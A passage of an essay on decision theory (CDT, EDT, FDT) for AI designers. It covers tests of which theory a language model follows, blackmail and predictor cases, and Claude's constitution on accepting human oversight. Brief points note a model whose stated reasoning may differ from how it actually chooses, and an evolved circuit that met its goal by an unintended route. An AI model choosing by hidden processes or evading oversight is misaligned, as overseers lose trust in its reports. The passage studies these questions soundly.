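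Better disguises would help, especially if testers used sets of cases on which the theories disagree. In one story, a supplier might give good terms only to agents it expects to refuse a small extra payment. In one version, the supplier would predict the choice by modelling the agent's reasoning, and in another it would use a trait unrelated to that reasoning. In a third, the agent would see that it had already received the good terms. An FDT agent should refuse the payment only in the first and third versions, and a textbook EDT agent only in the first two. If a model that endorses FDT followed FDT's pattern across dozens of unrelated stories, memorised answers would be a much less likely explanation.

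The choices should also have real consequences. A language model that says it would leave $1,000 behind gives up nothing. Testers could give it a job and let it choose between computing budgets that affect how well it can do that job. Oesterheld points out that Newcomb's problem is easy to stage for software that testers can copy. A program could run the model 100 times in advance and fill the larger budget only if the model usually leaves the smaller one behind. Since a CDT agent might suspect that it was in one of these trial runs, testers would also need a version that bases the forecast on records of earlier choices.

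Inspecting the model's internals could provide more direct evidence. Researchers would look for an internal quantity that tracks how likely the opaque box is to be full, and measure it while the model considers each act. In a model that uses EDT, the quantity should be higher when the model considers one-boxing than when it considers two-boxing, whatever the predictor's method. In a model that uses CDT, it should stay the same, and in one that uses FDT, it should change only if the predictor models the agent's reasoning. Researchers would then alter the quantity to see whether the model's choice changes as the theory implies. If it doesn't, the model may be able to produce the calculation when asked but choose by a different process.

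## Which decision procedure should a designer build into an agent?

In the standard problem, a designer chooses her agent's decision procedure at time 0, before the predictor has examined anything. CDT, EDT and FDT all favour building an agent that one-boxes at that point, so she should build one whichever theory she accepts.

The theories also recommend the same design in cases where they would recommend different choices to the agent itself, such as the transparent Newcomb problem and the smoking lesion problem. In the latter, a designer who accepts EDT should build an agent that smokes, because if her design settles whether the agent smokes, smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion and is still worth $1,000. So under EDT, as under CDT, a designer sometimes shouldn't build an agent that follows the theory she accepts.

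### How far the agreement goes

Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, said in an online question-and-answer session in November 2019 that he suspected Christiano was too charitable in expecting causal decision theorists to agree that a machine shouldn't use CDT. He wanted to hear from them directly. Ben Garfinkel, who is sympathetic to CDT, replied that he agreed a machine shouldn't use it, and that the few other CDT supporters he knew didn't want to build machines that did. He inferred that people who design AI systems can mostly ignore the academic dispute, because they should usually build the same thing whichever of the rival criteria they accept.

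Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, thought this separated the two questions too sharply. He argued that what makes a decision good is the same in a brain and a machine, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator. Garfinkel accepted that. He had meant to distinguish a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, a distinction that applies to brains and machines alike. But as the exchange went on, he became less confident that the theories converge. He still expected them all to favour building one-boxers and twins that cooperate with each other, but he suspected that they might diverge over cooperation between agents with no causal connection.

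That suspicion seems right, and the same problem arises elsewhere. CDT agrees with the other theories about what to build only when the design can causally influence whoever rewards or threatens the agent. Suppose a predictor studied the designer on Monday, forecast what kind of agent she would build, and filled the boxes. When she designs the agent on Tuesday, she is in Newcomb's problem herself, and the design is her choice at time 2.

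The table assumes that the forecaster, or the other designer, models or shares her reasoning.

| Situation | CDT designer builds | EDT designer builds | FDT designer builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor will examine the finished agent | one-boxer | one-boxer | one-boxer |
| A predictor forecast the design and has filled the boxes | two-boxer | one-boxer | one-boxer |
| The same, but the designer has seen that both boxes are full | two-boxer | two-boxer | one-boxer |
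| The designer supplies both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperator | cooperator | cooperator |
| Another designer supplies the second player | defector | cooperator | cooperator |
| A blackmailer will examine the finished agent | refuser | refuser | refuser |
| A blackmailer forecast the design and may already have struck | payer | refuser | refuser |
| The same, and the threat has arrived | payer | payer | refuser |

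A CDT designer could still agree with the others in the second row if she suspected she existed only in the predictor's model of her.

### Copies and similar agents

A designer who puts the same program into both players of a Prisoner's Dilemma should make it cooperate, because her choice causes both acts. If the program has already been copied and she can alter only one copy, she should make that copy defect. Soares and Fallenstein reject causal decision theory but think it gets this case right.

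The theories differ when someone else builds the second player. Let m be the probability that the two designers make the same choice. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0), EDT recommends building a cooperator if m is above 0.75, and CDT recommends building a defector whatever m is. FDT recommends building a cooperator if the two designers' reasoning computes the same function, but it gives no settled answer if their reasoning is only similar.

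A designer who follows EDT therefore needs an estimate of m, and can't get one directly by comparing the finished agents' answers to a questionnaire. Kundu and colleagues report that two agents answering the DTBench questions at random agree about 34 percent of the time. But two agents choosing at random between cooperating and defecting match half the time.

Bensinger used a voting example to illustrate correlations that predate a design. An agent adopts CDT's successor procedure at age 20 and later faces a vote in which like-minded people do better if they coordinate. Bensinger thought the agent would coordinate with friends whose thinking had converged with hers in the summer after her birthday, but would ignore similarities from growing up together. Garfinkel replied that the agent would ignore both, because changing only herself to respond to such correlations wouldn't cause a better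 result.

The answer probably depends on who influenced whom. If her new procedure changed how her friends think, then adopting it caused some of the similarity, and CDT counts that part. CDT doesn't count any similarity that came from her friends changing her.

The same distinction applies to a company whose designs other companies copy. Suppose any agent can pay $10 to give 2 cents to every agent in a large group, including itself. Other companies will use this company's design for 300 later agents. Another 600 agents came from earlier designers who reasoned as this company does, though the company doesn't know what they decided. Under CDT, the company counts only its own agent and the 300 copies, so building an agent that pays brings that agent 301 × $0.02 = $6.02, less than the $10 it costs. Under FDT, the company also counts the 600 earlier agents, so the return is 901 × $0.02 = $18.02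 and the agent should pay. EDT gives the same answer as FDT if the company is sure that the earlier designers decided as it will.

### Threats aimed at the designer

Retro blackmail, in which the blackmailer reasons about a machine's original code, works because CDT's successor ignores forecasts that it can't influence. A blackmailer could also study the designer. Suppose a researcher forecasts with 99 percent accuracy what the designer will build, and has already released a virus if she expects an agent that would pay $100 million to disable it. The designer doesn't know whether the virus is out. If it is, an agent that refuses to pay will lose $150 million.

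EDT gives an expected loss of $99 million for building an agent that pays and $1.5 million for building one that refuses. FDT gives the same figures if the researcher modelled the designer's reasoning. CDT recommends building the agent that pays, for the same reason as in retro blackmail.

If the designer then learns that the virus has been released, EDT switches to recommending an agent that pays, and only FDT still recommends one that refuses. FDT's advice is hard to follow when the designer expects to lose another $50 million by refusing. But a designer known to abandon the policy of refusal once the virus is out would attract the threat in the first place.

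An agent that reliably refuses blackmail offers little protection if its designer would reprogram it to pay, because the blackmailer then has to forecast what the designer and the agent would do together. To get the full benefit of the design, the designer would have to give up the ability to change it, and a designer who worries that the agent may have other faults would be reluctant to do that.

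### When some predictors are reversed

A designer may also have to allow for predictors that, like the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, reward two-boxing. Suppose that some predictors are reversed, so that they put the million in the opaque box when they expect the agent to take both. The agent can't tell which kind it faces. Both kinds examine the finished agent and are 99 percent accurate about the choice it is about to make. If ordinary predictors make up a fraction f of the cases, the average payoffs are:

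- one-boxer: 990,000f + 10,000(1 − f) = 10,000 + 980,000f
- two-boxer: 11,000f + 991,000(1 − f) = 991,000 − 980,000f

The one-boxer does better when 1,960,000f is greater than 981,000, which happens when ordinary predictors make up more than about 50.05 percent of cases. At exactly half, the one-boxer averages $500,000 and the two-boxer $501,000. At 40 percent, they average $402,000 and $599,000. This arithmetic holds under all three theories because the designer finishes the agent before the predictors examine it.

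An agent that could recognise each kind of predictor would take one box from ordinary predictors and two from reversed ones. When the two kinds are equally common, it would average $990,500, which is $489,500 more than the better of the two fixed dispositions. So improving the agent's ability to recognise predictors may be worth much more than refining its decision theory.

An FDT agent's success depends on its beliefs about predictors. If it knows how common ordinary and reversed predictors are, it will calculate the expected payoffs and choose correctly, so defenders of FDT can say that reversed predictors are no objection to their theory. But suppose that ordinary predictors make up only a tenth of cases and the agent thinks they are in the majority. It will take one box and average $108,000, while a machine that always takes both will average $893,000.

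An agent can also do worse because it predicts well. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which a person and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The person knows that the machine runs UDT and can foresee her choice, so she writes 9. The machine foresees this and writes 1.

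A designer might do better with a machine that always writes 5. A player who checked how the machine plays would write 5 too, and the machine would get $5. But it would get nothing against a player who wrote 9 without checking. If everyone who doesn't check writes 9, this machine does better as long as more than a fifth of players check.

### Why the answer may be messy

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill concludes that the best procedure to code into an AI will be "far messier" than CDT, EDT or FDT. It will depend on facts about the agent's world, as the reversed predictors illustrate, and on the agent's computing power.

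Even a small problem can have too many policies to check one by one. An agent that chooses between two acts in each of 100 possible situations has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would take some 40,000 years. Usually an agent can avoid this by choosing separately for each situation, but this can fail when a predictor rewards the agent in one situation for what it would do in another.

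In a medical version of his example of choosing a theory for one's child, MacAskill would hope that a daughter who might carry a gene for cancer followed EDT, but if he knew that she didn't carry it, he would hope that she followed CDT. This works less well as advice to a designer, because teaching his daughter EDT wouldn't remove the gene, even though learning that she follows EDT might be a welcome sign that she lacks it.

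The ideal theories are also unfinished. Soares and Fallenstein give a version of UDT that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some policy would lead to each one. No computer could run it in full, because no program can always tell whether a proof exists. They offer it as a definition of the best policy, but that definition can pick out the wrong one. Suppose a program always outputs "low", which earns 1, although "medium" would have earned 2 and "high" 3. Since the program never outputs "medium", one can prove that if it did, it would earn 3, because anything follows from a false assumption. The procedure may therefore return "medium" as the best policy.

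### Why study ideal theories anyway?

Soares and Fallenstein would not be surprised that nobody can run these procedures. They argue for studying them because testing can't show that a powerful system will decide well in circumstances its programmers never imagined. They cite an experiment in which an evolutionary program, meant to produce an oscillating circuit, instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. To be confident about new situations, they argue, designers need to understand why a procedure makes good decisions, which requires being able to say what a good decision is.

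A capable system left to improve its own decision theory may not fix the theory's flaws. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a system starting from CDT would judge improvements by CDT's standard, and so keep the weakness that retro blackmail exploits. Designers could instead ask the system to work out which theory people would have wanted after more thought, but they would first have to trust it to make that decision well.

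Bensinger said that fear of someone programming CDT into an AI was never MIRI's main reason for studying decision theory. He didn't mind if good reasoning arose incidentally in a system, as long as it did arise and the system was safe. He was concerned that CDT and EDT give such odd advice that people must be misunderstanding something basic about how decisions work. Garfinkel doubted that a criterion of rightness would help clear up that misunderstanding. He said that learning hedonistic utilitarianism was true wouldn't teach us much about the computer science of making decisions.

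The two sides are partly talking about different uses of a theory. MacAskill is probably right that no designer will install CDT, EDT or FDT as it stands. An ideal theory could still help a designer check a rough procedure, much as exact solutions to chess endgames with few pieces reveal the mistakes of programs that play by rules of thumb. This check requires an agreed solution. The designer has one for Newcomb's problem with a predictor that will examine the finished agent, but for the disputed rows of the table she would have to choose a theory first.

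Barnett notes in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that someone deciding what to program into an AI can dismiss a problem because the AI will never face it, while someone looking for the ideal theory can't. A designer could therefore set aside the Bomb case. Copies and predictors are harder to dismiss, since Barnett expects AI systems to encounter them much more often than people do, partly because others may be able to read the systems' source code.

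Designers still use Newcomb's problem to motivate their work. Aryal and colleagues, who built the agent that compares whole policies, say that CDT and EDT agents both misrepresent the problem's causal structure. Causal decision theorists would deny that their causal graph is wrong. A designer who doesn't accept the criticism can still have good reason to build an agent that compares policies.

### What should the agent believe about its choice?

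Suppose a designer accepts CDT and builds a one-boxer. By her own standard, she does the right thing at time 0, and the agent does the wrong thing at time 2 when it leaves the $1,000. So she has to decide what the agent should think about its own choice.

A designer who accepts FDT can want the agent to share her view. For a designer who accepts CDT, the obvious way to keep the agent one-boxing is to have it believe that one-boxing is rational, but she thinks this belief is false, and it could affect the agent's other choices. An agent that believed FDT would also give up money, or in an extreme case a leg, to satisfy a predictor that had finished its work before anyone designed the agent. It might give its users advice that the designer thinks is wrong.

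Alternatively, the agent could believe CDT and one-box anyway. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* imagines such an agent at the cash machine in Parfit's hitchhiker. The agent thinks that paying is "obviously irrational" but can't imagine walking away, and concludes that this is just the kind of person it has become. But an agent that regards its own act as a mistake may eventually correct it. If it takes both boxes in a fraction e of cases, and the predictor foresees these lapses as accurately as everything else, it wins 990,000 − 979,000e dollars on average, so each percentage point of lapses costs $9,790. The CDT designer would have to weigh that loss against the harm a false belief might do elsewhere.

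She could also give the agent a rule and no opinion about whether following it is rational. Askell and Carlsmith give a reason to be wary of this in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of the character it wants Claude to have. They write that the company generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and decision procedures, and tries to explain the rules it does impose. They think training even a narrow behaviour can change a model's view of what it is. For example, a model that always had to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

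Askell and Carlsmith make an exception for cases where a lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". Their reasoning is close to the argument for building an agent that refuses blackmail, and it doesn't depend on FDT. People who want to pressure a model can observe how the finished model behaves, so a designer who follows CDT also has reason to make it firm.

The company also wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that its other values require doing so. It therefore accepts that a well-designed model might do something the model itself judges to be unethical. Askell and Carlsmith try to reduce this conflict by arguing that a good person in Claude's position would accept such oversight for now, because training is still imperfect. If Claude finds that convincing, it can see its restraint as right in itself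 as well as useful to its designer. They want Claude to understand their reasons and ideally agree with them, but they want it to show restraint even if it disagrees.

Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that Claude's constitution never explicitly discusses functional decision theory (FDT). He thinks that FDT is correct, that both Claude and Anthropic should follow it, and that saying so would be the most important improvement to the document. He regards the constitution as partly a negotiation. Claude and other companies' models can see how Anthropic treats Claude, so he thinks Anthropic should visibly make decisions in a way that gives these models reason to cooperate.

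That argument gives Anthropic a reason to be trustworthy, but CDT gives it the same reason, since the models will respond to what Anthropic does. Telling Claude that FDT is correct would make a difference mainly in cases where the theories disagree, such as threats that have already arrived and dealings with agents that other companies built independently. Mowshowitz concedes that FDT has open problems, and several of them concern these cases. A company unsure which theory is right could tell its model only what the theories agree on and leave the rest to its judgment. But a blackmailer who can't tell whether the model would pay may threaten it to find out.
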